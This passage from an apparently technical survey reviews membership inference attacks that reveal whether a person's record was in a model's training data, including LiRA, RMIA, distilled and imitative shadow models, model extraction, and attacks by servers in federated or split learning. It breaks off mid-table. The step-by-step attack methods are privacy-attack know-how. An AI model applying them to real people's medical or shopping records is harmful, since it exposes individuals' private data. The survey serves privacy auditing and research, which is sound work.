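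The shadow model has never trained on Alice's record, whether or not the target has. Li and Zhang argue that the attack still works because the target responds differently to members and non-members, and a model trained on its predictions learns some of that difference. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for a crude rule that labels every correctly classified record a member. The 0.815 implies a 63-point gap between training and test accuracy, so this target was badly overfitted. On CIFAR-100 and a face dataset, the attack did about as well as the crude rule.

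If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can use distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's whole prediction vector. Xu and Tan (2025), in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, built an attack called DSMIM-MIA on this idea:

1. Split the auxiliary data into a reference set and a shadow set.
2. Train a reference model on half of the reference set, using true labels. It plays the part of the target.
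3. On random subsets of the shadow set, distil one group of shadow models from the reference model and another from the target.
4. For each record in the reference set, compute the reference model's loss, and the mean and standard deviation of the loss across the shadow models distilled from it.
5. Train a small neural network to predict from these three numbers whether the reference model trained on the record.
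6. Compute the same three numbers for Alice's record, using the target and its own shadow models, and give them to the network.

Distillation removes the need for labels only for the shadow models, although Xu and Tan write that it eliminates the dependence on labels. The reference model trains on true labels, and every loss requires the true class. In their experiments the reference and shadow sets had 20,000 images each, so half of the auxiliary data had to be labelled.

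In a stronger version of DSMIM-MIA, the attacker also trains some shadow models on the records under test. With 32 shadow models, this version found 49.7% of CIFAR-100 members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 44.2% for the likelihood-ratio attack. The ordinary version, which doesn't train shadow models on those records, found 40.7%, compared with 0.4% for a likelihood-ratio attack under the same restriction. Random guessing would find 1%, so the restricted likelihood-ratio attack must have been working badly, and the size of DSMIM-MIA's lead over it means little.

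Xu and Tan also measured the effect of replacing true labels with distillation in shadow training, keeping everything else the same. On CIFAR-10, at the same false-positive rate, their attack found 20.4% of members with distilled shadow models and 19.8% with labelled ones. With a likelihood-ratio test in place of the small network, the figures were 18.1% and 19.2%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so true labels hardly mattered for finding members at a low false-positive rate. However, distillation lowered the AUC of the likelihood-ratio test from 0.801 to 0.649.

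### Imitating one particular target

In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues use the target's outputs to reduce the number of models the attacker needs, rather than the number of labels. Ordinary shadow models are trained without reference to the target, so their outputs on Alice's record vary widely and the attacker needs many of them to get a stable estimate. Du and colleagues instead train 10 pairs of models to match the target's outputs. In each pair, the "out" model shows what the target would output for Alice's record if it had not trained on it, and the "in" model shows what the target would output for a member.

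Both start with the same warm-up on true labels. To finish the out model, the attacker trains it to match the target's probabilities on auxiliary records by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i\big(\log p_i^{\text{out}} - \log p_i^{\text{target}}\big)^2$$

where $c$ is the number of classes. The weights $w_i$ favour the true class and the likeliest wrong class. With 100 classes, each of these two counts 11 times as much as any other.

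To make the in model, the attacker starts again from the warmed-up version and trains it for another 20 passes on "pivot" records, the 100 auxiliary records in each class on which the target has the lowest loss. The attacker can prepare all of this before knowing about Alice, and later uses the pivots in her class to estimate how the target would behave on her record if that record were a member.

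The score for a record is the log of the true class's probability divided by the highest probability of any other class. The attacker averages this score over the out models for Alice's record and over the in models for the pivots in her class, then computes

$$\Lambda = (s_{\text{target}} - \bar{s}_{\text{out}})^2 - (s_{\text{target}} - \bar{s}_{\text{in}})^2$$

Suppose the target's score for Alice is 6, the out average is 2 and the in average is 7. Then $\Lambda = 16 - 1 = 15$, a large positive value, which suggests that Alice is a member.

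The table gives the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate and the computing time on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. None of the attacks could train on the records under test. The strongest competing attack used 256 shadow models.

| Target's data | Imitative attack | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.42% in 6.7 hours | 1.84% in 143 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.32% in 13.4 hours | 5.01% in 287 hours |
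| Shopping, 100 classes | 9.54% in 0.12 hours | 2.28% in 3.0 hours |

When Du and colleagues replaced imitation with ordinary shadow training, the CIFAR-10 figure fell from 3.42% to 1.46%. Standard distillation gave 2.46%. Imitation using only the target's predicted classes gave 2.03%, so the target's probabilities account for much of the benefit.

This attack does not reduce the attacker's need for labels. Du and colleagues use true labels for the warm-up and the weights, to compute every score, and to choose the pivots for the record under test.

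### Extracting a copy from predicted classes

An attacker with no auxiliary data can still attack a target that returns only classes, by making many queries about each record. Li and Zhang's boundary attack alters a picture until the predicted class changes. Needing a large alteration suggests membership, because training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training records. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, the average alteration had a size of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The attacker sets the threshold by altering images of random pixels in the same way. The attack had an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100 after 131 queries per picture, and stopped improving after about 2,500.

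The queries add up when there are many people to test. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, use the queries once, to extract a copy of the target, and then run the boundary attack on the copy. They start from a small auxiliary set, 150 records for the location data and 1,000 each for the shopping and hospital data, and label it with the target's predictions. They train a first copy on these records, then repeat the following steps until the query budget runs out.

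1. Make four duplicates of each auxiliary record and flip a few features at random, about 8% of them in the shopping data.
2. Keep the altered records on which the current copy is least certain.
3. Group these into clusters and keep a varied selection.
4. From the selection, keep the records closest to those on which the copy and the target disagree most.
5. Query the target for their classes, add them to the training data and retrain the copy.

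In the results below, agreement is the share of new records that the copy and the target assign to the same class. The last two columns give the AUC of the membership attack on the copy and on the target.

| Data | Queries | Agreement | AUC on the copy | AUC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 1,000 | 0.474 | 0.590 | 0.892 |
| Locations | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Locations | 100,000 | 0.913 | 0.896 | 0.892 |
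| Shopping | 10,000 | 0.592 | 0.566 | 0.873 |
| Shopping | 100,000 | 0.727 | 0.715 | 0.873 |
| Shopping | 1,000,000 | 0.962 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Texas hospital stays | 10,000 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.842 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100,000 | 0.780 | 0.716 | 0.842 |
| Texas hospital stays | 1,000,000 | 0.886 | 0.811 | 0.842 |

Once the copy agrees closely enough with the target, it leaks nearly as much as the target does. On the hospital data, which have 6,170 features, a small gap remained even after a million queries, particularly at low false-positive rates. All the targets were deliberately overfitted, with training accuracy near 100%.

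Oksuz and colleagues describe their query budget as enough to test about 1% of the training set directly. They assume that a direct attack makes 10,000 queries per record, so testing 1% of 10,000 records takes a million queries. Extraction therefore takes fewer queries only when the attacker tests more than about 100 records. If 2,500 queries per record were enough, as in Li and Zhang's image tests, that threshold would rise to 400.

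Their paper also states the decision rule backwards, classifying records close to the boundary as members. This is probably a writing error, since they ran the attack with a standard software package.

### How much data, and how close a match

More auxiliary data helps, but sometimes only slightly. Li and Zhang varied the number of auxiliary images in the transfer attack from 5,000 to 42,000 against a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 7,000. They also tried nine shadow architectures, from 0.86 million parameters to more than 4.6 million, against a target with 3.84 million. The AUC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every combination. The attack did better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to a relatively larger auxiliary set, but the small variation in AUC gives that explanation little support.

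The other recent attacks also tolerate a wrong guess about the architecture. Du and colleagues found that their attack did only slightly worse when the imitative models differed in design from the target, and they suggest that training on the target's outputs makes up for the difference. Xu and Tan found that a shadow model much larger than the target still worked well, but a much smaller one did worse. An attacker who doesn't know the target's size is therefore better off with a large shadow model.

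A mismatch in the data hurts the attack more. The CINIC-10 image collection combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes a test with targets trained on the ImageNet pictures and shadow models trained on the CIFAR-10 ones. Every individual attack did significantly worse than without the mismatch, although an ensemble of several attacks still beat each of them. Du and colleagues tried the reverse, with a CIFAR-10 target and ImageNet pictures for the attacker. Overall accuracy held up fairly well, but the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell noticeably. Pictures of the same ten classes are a close match by real-world standards, so an attacker with less similar data could do worse.

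The worst case for the attacker is an auxiliary set with no records from Alice's class. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) removed one class at a time from the attacker's data, using CIFAR-100 with its labels merged into 20 broad classes. With 16 shadow models, the likelihood-ratio attack found an average of 1.4% of the missing class's members at a 1% false-positive rate, while guessing would find 1%. A shadow model trained without a class gives it a probability of almost zero. The target's ordinary confidence in that class is high by comparison, so the attack labels both members and non-members as members.

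Thaker and colleagues did better with quantile regression, which uses no shadow models. The attacker queries the target with the auxiliary records and scores each one by the gap between the target's two highest outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The attacker then trains one model to predict, from a record's content, the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. If Alice's record scores higher than the model predicts for it, the attacker calls her a member. None of these steps requires a true label.

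This attack found 3.8% of the missing class's members on average, and for a single class it found up to 11 times as many as the likelihood-ratio attack. On CINIC-10 its advantage was small. On ImageNet, an attacker with data from only a tenth of the classes also found 3.8%, about half of what an attacker with data from all the classes could find. These rates are low, but they show that the attack can still work when the attacker has no data from a class.

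### Who has such data

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) calls access to records that closely resemble the training data a "strong and arguably unrealistic assumption". That criticism concerns models that generate artificial data, but shadow attacks on classifiers depend on the same assumption. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) says, however, that attackers can get auxiliary data from public records, social media or earlier breaches. For example, the Texas health department had published the hospital records that Shokri and colleagues used in their experiments.

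The objection applies more to an outsider than to an attacker in the same line of business. A hospital that trains a model jointly with others has labelled records for its own patients. A rival shop knows what its own customers bought, and an auditor may be able to ask the model's owner for a sample. Their data may still come from a somewhat different population, with the losses described above. In vertical federated learning, a partner also has only its own columns, which aren't enough to train a shadow model of the whole network.

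Auditors can find it harder than attackers to get auxiliary data. Thaker and colleagues' main example is checking whether a model was trained on images of child sexual abuse. The law severely restricts who may hold such images, so the auditor can't collect a set to train shadow models on.

The table lists what each variant needs. The record counts are the numbers the researchers used, not proven minimums. The "tested record" is the one whose membership the attacker wants to know.

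| Attack variant | Auxiliary records | True labels | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models on real records (Shokri and colleagues) | 177,324 for the shopping model | All auxiliary records and the tested record | 1 per tested record |
| Shadow models on synthesised records (Shokri and colleagues) | None | Tested record | About 4.7 million, then 1 per tested record |
| Shadow model from another domain (Salem and colleagues) | An unrelated dataset | The unrelated dataset only | 1 per tested record |
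| Transfer attack (Li and Zhang) | 5,000 to 42,000 | Tested record | 1 per auxiliary record, none per tested record |
| Boundary attack (Li and Zhang) | None | None | From about 130 to several thousand per tested record |
| DSMIM-MIA, ordinary version (Xu and Tan) | 40,000 | Half of the auxiliary records and the tested record | At least 1 per shadow-set record, then 8 per tested record |
| Imitative attack (Du and colleagues) | Tens of thousands | All auxiliary records and the tested record | At least 1 per auxiliary record, then 1 to 18 per tested record |
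| LoMime (Oksuz and colleagues) | 150 to 1,000 | None | 100,000 to 1 million, then none |
| Quantile regression (Thaker and colleagues) | Similar records, even without the tested record's class | None | 1 per auxiliary record, then 1 per tested record |

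## Comparing each record with its own baseline

Records differ in how hard they are to predict, and a single loss threshold doesn't account for this. Suppose a hospital's model predicts each patient's main procedure. Alice's case is typical, so the model predicts her procedure confidently even if it wasn't trained on her record. Bob has a rare combination of conditions, and models that weren't trained on his record usually get his procedure wrong. A low loss is therefore much stronger evidence of membership for Bob than for Alice.

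Carlini and colleagues measured this variation by training 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For individual pictures, they compared the losses of models that had trained on the picture with the losses of models that hadn't. Some pictures had a low loss either way. Others had a high loss when left out, and training brought the loss close to zero for only some of these. No single loss threshold can separate members from non-members across all these pictures. Non-members that are easy to classify also rank among the pictures with the lowest losses, which helps explain why only 48% of the lowest-loss pictures in the group's earlier test were members.

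Song and Mittal used a separate threshold for each class, which helps only if difficulty varies mainly between classes. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, per-class thresholds raised the AUC by about 2% but didn't help to find members at low false-positive rates.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) compares each record with its own baseline. The attacker weighs the hypothesis that the target was trained on Alice's record against the hypothesis that it was not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that finds the most members at a given false-positive rate divides the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Nobody can calculate those probabilities for a whole neural network, so Carlini and colleagues reduce the evidence to the target's confidence in the record's true class and use shadow models to estimate how that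 confidence varies.

1. Draw a random set of auxiliary records. Train one shadow model on the set with Alice's record added (an "in" model) and another on the set without it (an "out" model). Repeat with fresh sets.
2. Query every shadow model with Alice's record and save $p$, the probability of her true class.
3. Convert each $p$ to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit one normal curve to the "in" values and another to the "out" values.
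5. Query the target with Alice's record and convert its confidence in the same way, which gives $s$.
6. Divide the height of the "in" curve at $s$ by the height of the "out" curve at $s$, and call Alice a member if the ratio is above a threshold.

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Step 3 spreads out confidences that lie close to 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.9999 convert to 4.6 and 9.2. The converted values roughly follow a normal curve, whereas the raw confidence and the loss do not. A normal curve needs only a mean and a variance, so the attacker can fit it with a modest number of models and use it to estimate how likely rare values are. Counting shadow models would not work at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because 256 models are too few to measure something that happens once in a thousand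 times.

For two invented records, both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target's converted confidence is 5.5 on each record, so it gives the true class a probability of 0.996 and has a loss of 0.004.

| Record | "In" mean | "Out" mean | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 6 | 3 | $e^{(2.5^2 - 0.5^2)/2}$ | 20 |
| Easy | 6 | 5.9 | $e^{(0.4^2 - 0.5^2)/2}$ | 0.96 |

The target's confidence in the hard record is 20 times as likely if the record is a member as if it is not, while its confidence in the easy record is about equally likely in both cases. A loss threshold would classify both records the same way.

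An attacker testing many records can use the same shadow models for all of them. Carlini and colleagues trained each shadow model on a random half of a pool of records, so that every record was in half of the training sets. They used 256 models for most datasets. Using more than 64 brought diminishing gains, and with fewer than 64, estimating one variance for all records worked better than estimating a separate one for each.

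The table compares LiRA with earlier attacks. Carlini and colleagues trained the target models with standard measures against overfitting. Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack also calibrates to each record, by setting a threshold midway between the record's average "in" and "out" losses.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
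|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Shadow models and attack classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3% | 59.6% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Per-class thresholds (Song and Mittal) | 0.1% | 59.5% | 1.4% | 77.3% |
| Per-record thresholds (Sablayrolles and colleagues) | 1.7% | 56.3% | 7.4% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% | 27.6% | 82.6% |

Per-record thresholds made the attack less accurate overall but much better at confidently identifying members. Most of LiRA's further gain on CIFAR-10 came from adding the conversion and the normal curves, which together raised the share of members found from 1.7% to 5.6%, and from querying the target with mirrored and shifted copies of each picture, like those used in training, which raised it to 8.4%.

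Unusual records were the most exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set. For each picture, they divided the distance between its "in" and "out" means by the sum of the two standard deviations. This ratio is 1.5 for the invented hard record and 0.05 for the easy one. In the experiment, it was close to 0 for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, somewhat larger for similar pictures from ImageNet, and much larger for pictures with random labels.

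The gap between training and test accuracy again only partly predicted leakage. Some CIFAR-10 classifiers with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in the share of members that LiRA found, and the more accurate classifiers tended to leak more.

### Training only "out" models

The full attack, which Carlini and colleagues call online, requires new shadow models whenever a new person needs testing. Their offline version trains all the shadow models in advance, without the records under test, so it has only an "out" curve. The score is the probability that a model which had not trained on the record would be less confident than the target:

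$$\Pr[Z \le s], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)$$

For the hard record above, the target's confidence is 2.5 standard deviations above the "out" mean, and the score is 0.994. For the easy record, the target's confidence is 0.4 standard deviations below the "out" mean, and the score is 0.34.

The missing "in" curve matters for records that a model barely learns. Take a third record with an "out" mean of 3 and an "in" mean of 3.1. At a confidence of 5.5, its offline score is also 0.994, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.3, because confidence that high is almost as unlikely for a member as for a non-member.

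Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline attack was nearly as effective as the online one. On CIFAR-10, it found 7.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 8.4% for the online attack. But Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and got much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, the offline attack had an AUC of 0.55 with 127 "out" models, and the online attack, which used another 127 "in" models, had an AUC of 0.72. They note that two other groups had seen the same discrepancy, so the original offline figures look too optimistic.

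### A comparison with other people's records

Zarifzadeh and colleagues' own attack, RMIA, adds a comparison with the general population. It starts by dividing the target's confidence in Alice's true class by the average confidence of the shadow models. Suppose the target's confidence is 0.90 and the average is 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The attacker calculates the same ratio for many records from the population, and Alice's score is the share of those records that she beats:

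$$\text{score}(x) = \Pr_{z}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)\,/\,\bar{p}(x)}{p_{\text{target}}(z)\,/\,\bar{p}(z)} \ge \gamma\right]$$

Here $x$ is Alice's record, $z$ is a random record from the population and $\bar{p}$ is the average over shadow models. With $\gamma = 1$, an attacker who labels every record with a score of at least 0.99 as a member should mislabel about 1% of non-members. The offline version has no "in" models, so it scales up the "out" average to account for the confidence that "in" models would have added.

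RMIA's advantage is clearest when the attacker can train only a few models. With a single shadow model, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.69, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA. With four, it found 2.9% of members at a 0.01% false-positive rate, while online LiRA found 1.4%. The attack needs population records, but 2,500 worked almost as well as 25,000.

With hundreds of models, the ranking is less clear. Zarifzadeh and colleagues still found RMIA slightly ahead of LiRA on CIFAR-10 and about level with it on CIFAR-100. But in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found LiRA ahead when shadow models could include the tested records. At a 0.1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 37.6% of members and RMIA 30.1%. RMIA is still the better choice for an attacker with little computing power.

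### Sharing parts among shadow models

Bai and colleagues build their shared shadow models from a mixture of experts, a network in which several layers each have interchangeable versions called experts. Their usual design has four such layers with four experts each. Choosing one expert per layer gives a path through the network that works as a complete shadow model, so this design has $4^4 = 256$ possible paths.

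Bai and colleagues assign each training record to randomly chosen paths and keep the assignment fixed, because the attacker needs to see how different models respond to the same record and to know which of them trained on it. An ordinary mixture of experts, in which the network learns which experts suit each input, would be useless for this.

Paths that share experts tend to behave alike, which makes them less informative. The training objective therefore combines the usual classification loss with two terms that push a pair of paths apart:

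$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{similar predictions}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{similar hidden outputs}}$$

Each path is trained on only a small part of the data, so it overfits less than an independent model would. To correct this, Bai and colleagues select 64 paths and train them further on about 10% of the full training set. For their larger attacks, they build four such networks and take 64 paths from each.

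For an attack on a large CIFAR-100 classifier, the method cut the time to train LiRA's shadow models from 154 hours to under 15. The attack then found 48% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 50% using 128 independent models. The rate fell more for another architecture, VGG16, from 36% to 31%. Sharing can also make the attack stronger when computing power is scarce. One shared network took slightly less time to train than two independent models and raised offline LiRA's true-positive rate from 22% to 32%. Bai and colleagues warn that the method may do worse with little auxiliary data because the shared network has more parameters to train.

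### Cascading and proxy attacks

LiRA tests each person separately, even when the attacker has a long list of candidates. Du and colleagues point out that the verdicts depend on one another once the attacker has seen the target's outputs. Suppose two patients have nearly identical records and the target is unusually confident about both. If the attacker learns that one is a member, that may explain the target's confidence about the other.

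Their cascading attack uses the safest verdicts to improve the rest:

1. Train shadow models on random subsets of the candidates and run an ordinary attack such as LiRA.
2. Treat one shadow model as a practice target, since its members are known. Set an upper threshold at the highest score of any of its non-members, and a lower threshold at the tenth-lowest score of its members.
3. Fix every candidate above the upper threshold as a member and every candidate below the lower one as a non-member.
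4. Train new shadow models that include all the fixed members and exclude all the fixed non-members, then attack again.
5. Repeat up to 10 times, or until a round adds fewer than 30 new verdicts of either kind. Then run a final attack using the shadow models from every round.

With LiRA as the base attack, this raised the share of CIFAR-100 members found at a 0.001% false-positive rate from 23.2% to 36.7%, and the share of CIFAR-10 members from 2.6% to 3.9%. The CIFAR-100 attack took 71 hours on eight A100 processors, up from 10 hours. A faster version with 64 shadow models per round still beat LiRA for the same computing time.

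The method gives no advantage to an attacker who wants to test only one person's record. On handwritten digits, it found 0.77% of members at that false-positive rate when it tested all 60,000 candidates together, 0.27% in groups of 100, and 0.12% one at a time. In the main experiments, the attacker also held a pool of records that few outsiders would have, since it contained the target model's entire training set and half of its records were members.

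The proxy attack is for an attacker who must train all the shadow models before learning whose record to test. It takes the "out" curve from Alice's own record, as offline LiRA does, and estimates the missing "in" curve from auxiliary records that some of the shadow models trained on. The attacker can use all the auxiliary records, only those in Alice's class, or only the ten most like hers. Du and colleagues' imitative attack uses pivot records for the same purpose.

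The table gives the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate when no attack could train on the tested records.

| Target's data | Offline LiRA | Offline RMIA | Proxy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78% | 2.60% | 3.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.56% | 6.64% | 11.5% |
| Shopping | 0.06% | 0.14% | 2.28% |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.17% | 0.46% | 5.72% |

The proxy attack used 256 shadow models and took barely longer than LiRA. Its largest gains were on the shopping and hospital data, but attackers who could train on the tested records did far better. Online LiRA, which does this, found 24.2% of the hospital members, although its experiment divided the data differently. The proxy attack was noticeably weaker when the target had trained on CIFAR-10 and the attacker had only ImageNet pictures, because the proxies were less like the tested records.

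### Neighbours in place of shadow models

Training even one shadow model may take too much compute when the target is very large. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) proposes an attack that trains no shadow models. Offline LiRA estimates a record's "out" curve by querying many models with that record, whereas this attack queries only the target, using many similar records that the target has not trained on. It then fits a normal curve to the resulting values and checks how far above the curve the tested record's value lies.

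This only works if the target treats similar records similarly, and suitable neighbours are hard to choose. If a neighbour is too different, the target's confidence in it is a poor guide to how an "out" model would treat the tested record. If it is too close and the tested record is a member, training on that record also raises the target's confidence in the neighbour, which hides the difference the attack depends on.

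Rita and colleagues get neighbours either by picking the most similar pictures of the same class from a held-out test set or by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make altered versions of the tested picture. The alterations have to be fairly large, because slightly altered versions of one member produced a curve close to its "in" curve.

Their strongest version runs the neighbours through an early copy of the target, saved before the model had memorised individual pictures. An auditor inside the company may have such a copy, but an outsider usually won't. The table compares this version with a simple loss score and with offline LiRA, at a 0.1% false-positive rate and against targets with no privacy defence.

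| Target's data | Loss score | Neighbours and early copy | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 22.9% | 79.1% | 91.3% |

These rates are much higher than those in the earlier tables because Rita and colleagues tested 500 pictures that they had deliberately mislabelled. A model can learn a wrong label only by memorising it, so the results do not predict how many ordinary records the attack would expose. The comparison also favours the neighbour attack, because the researchers tried 36 settings for the image generator and reported the best score. A real attacker couldn't choose the best setting without already knowing some members. But the attack comes close to LiRA on these pictures without training any models, and should suit auditors who can plant mislabelled records in their own training data.

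### What an accusation is worth

Suppose an attack finds 75% of members and wrongly accuses 25% of non-members. Tested on equal numbers of each, it is right in 75% of its accusations. Now suppose that the attacker has 10,000 candidates and that 1% of them are members. The attack accuses 75 of the 100 members and 2,475 of the 9,900 non-members:

$$\frac{75}{75 + 2{,}475} \approx 2.9\%$$

About 97% of the accusations are false. A very low false-positive rate makes a much larger share of accusations correct. At a 0.1% rate, LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members. By the same calculation, about 46% of its accusations among these candidates would be correct. At 0.001%, it found only 2.2% of members, but about 96% of its accusations would be correct.

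The likelihood ratio for a single record needs the same adjustment. If Bob had the invented hard record, with a ratio of 20, and 1% of candidates were members, his odds of membership would rise from 1:99 to about 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks and found that most were unreliable under realistic membership rates. The exceptions had either no false positives or a false-positive rate of at most 0.001% and a precision of at least 95%.

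Setting a threshold that low is difficult in practice. Researchers often choose it using the target's own members and non-members, which a real attacker can't identify. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) instead set the threshold using the attacker's 256 shadow models. The actual false-positive rates differed from the intended ones. When at most 10% of candidates were members, precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower.

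They also made their targets harder to attack than those in most earlier tests, by combining several standard measures against overfitting and starting some targets from a network already trained on a large public dataset. Both steps weakened LiRA, and the second also made the targets more accurate. LiRA's success closely followed the ratio of a target's test loss to its training loss. This ratio can be large even when the gap between training and test accuracy is small, and a developer can compute it without running an attack.

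### Different runs, different members

Two attacks with similar scores may identify mostly different people. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compares seven attacks. Each attack is run six times with the same auxiliary data, and only the random choices differ between runs. Agreement between two runs is the number of members that both find, divided by the number that at least one finds. If each run finds 100 members and 50 of those are found by both, the agreement is $50/150 \approx 0.33$.

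At a 10% false-positive rate, the average agreement between runs of the same attack was below 0.4, except for the loss threshold, which involves no random choices. Runs disagreed mainly because each divided the auxiliary data differently among its shadow models. Using more shadow models increased agreement only slightly.

Different attacks also disagreed about which records were members. Even after pooling the members found in six runs of each attack, agreement between most pairs of attacks was below 0.4. When only the members an attack found in every run were counted, agreement was usually below 0.1. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, most attacks consistently identified fewer than 10 of about 15,000 members across repeated runs.

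An auditor who runs one attack once can miss many exposed people. Combining attacks and runs found five times as many CIFAR-10 members as the best single attack at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Keeping only the records that every run flagged as members gave a precision above 95% for several attacks, including LiRA, but missed most of the other members.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found the same instability in the records that LiRA flags at very low false-positive rates. The ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable from run to run, though the few records at the top still changed. LiRA's scores are therefore better for comparing the exposure of different groups of records than for proving that one person's record was in the training set.

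### Non-members from the same source

These false-positive rates are valid only if the non-members in the test resemble the members. In most experiments on image classifiers, researchers ensure this by randomly dividing one dataset into members and non-members. With a large commercial model, researchers often don't know the training set, so they collect known non-members afterwards. In one common design, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles about events in 2023. A classifier can separate the two groups by their dates without learning anything about the model.

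*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tests simple classifiers that never query the model. They separated members from non-members better than the published attacks did, even on datasets designed to remove differences between the two groups. Good attack results on those datasets therefore don't show that a model leaks membership. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) checks for this problem by repeating the attack on a model trained on entirely different data and counting only the accuracy above what the attack achieves there.

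Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that testing an attack on other non-members, even well-matched ones, can't prove that a particular record was in the training data. For Alice's record, the relevant false-positive rate is how often the attack would label it a member when the model was trained without it. Suppose models trained without her record have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, but always have a loss of 1 on other non-members. An attack that labels any record with a loss below 0.5 a member would make no mistakes on the other non-members, but would be wrong about Alice's record half the time. Measuring the rate for her record requires retraining the target many times without it, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large commercial model.

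They suggest that data owners can avoid the problem by planning ahead. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before releasing it. A model that was not trained on that number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of assigning it one of the 1,000 lowest losses among the one billion possibilities.

Most people have no such marker in their medical records. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that attacks often misclassify non-members as members when their records closely resemble a member's. An attack with a low average false-positive rate could therefore still misclassify Alice as a member because the hospital trained its model on a very similar patient's record.

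## Attacks by the server during split learning

Shadow training is easy to apply to horizontal federated learning. If several hospitals train a model this way, each already has a copy of the target model and labelled records of its own patients. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that this makes the attack easier than against an ordinary model.

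Unlike outsiders, participants can also keep a copy of the model from every round and track how its confidence in Alice's true class changes. The central server receives the hospitals' updates individually before averaging them, so it can try to work out which hospital treated her.

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) reports attack accuracies for a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The attack model takes gradients, hidden-layer outputs and losses from several rounds. The attacker trains it on records whose membership is known, so the attacker needs to know some true members but doesn't need shadow models.

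| Attacker | Only observes | Interferes with training |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, who sees only the combined updates | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Central server, which sees each participant's updates | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| Central server that also isolates one participant | – | 87.3% |

An active attacker changes the shared model to raise its loss on Alice's record. If one of the hospitals has her record, its next round of training pushes the loss back down; otherwise the loss tends to stay high. In the same setting, *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration* (2023) applies three attacks to the last update that a client sends: LiRA, which is calibrated, the loss threshold, and an attack based on changes in the loss.

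All of these attacks use the whole model to compute something from Alice's record, such as a prediction, a loss or a gradient. A split-learning server can't do that, because it lacks the client's layers. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) notes more generally that attacks on federated learning do not extend directly to split learning.

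The server could still complete most of the original shadow attack. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) assumes that the server can collect public data of the same kind as the client's, and that it knows the design of the client's layers because the two sides agree on it beforehand. The server could use this data and knowledge to train complete shadow models and an attack model, but it could not complete the last step, querying the target with Alice's record.

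Hospitals that train in turn pass the client layers to one another, so any one of them could give the server the layers it is missing to complete the model. Without such help, the server can train a stand-in client, which the next section covers.

### What each attacker sees

An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The table compares this server with an outsider who can only submit records to the finished model.

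| | Server, ordinary split | Server, U-shaped split | Outsider, either split |
|---|---|---|---|
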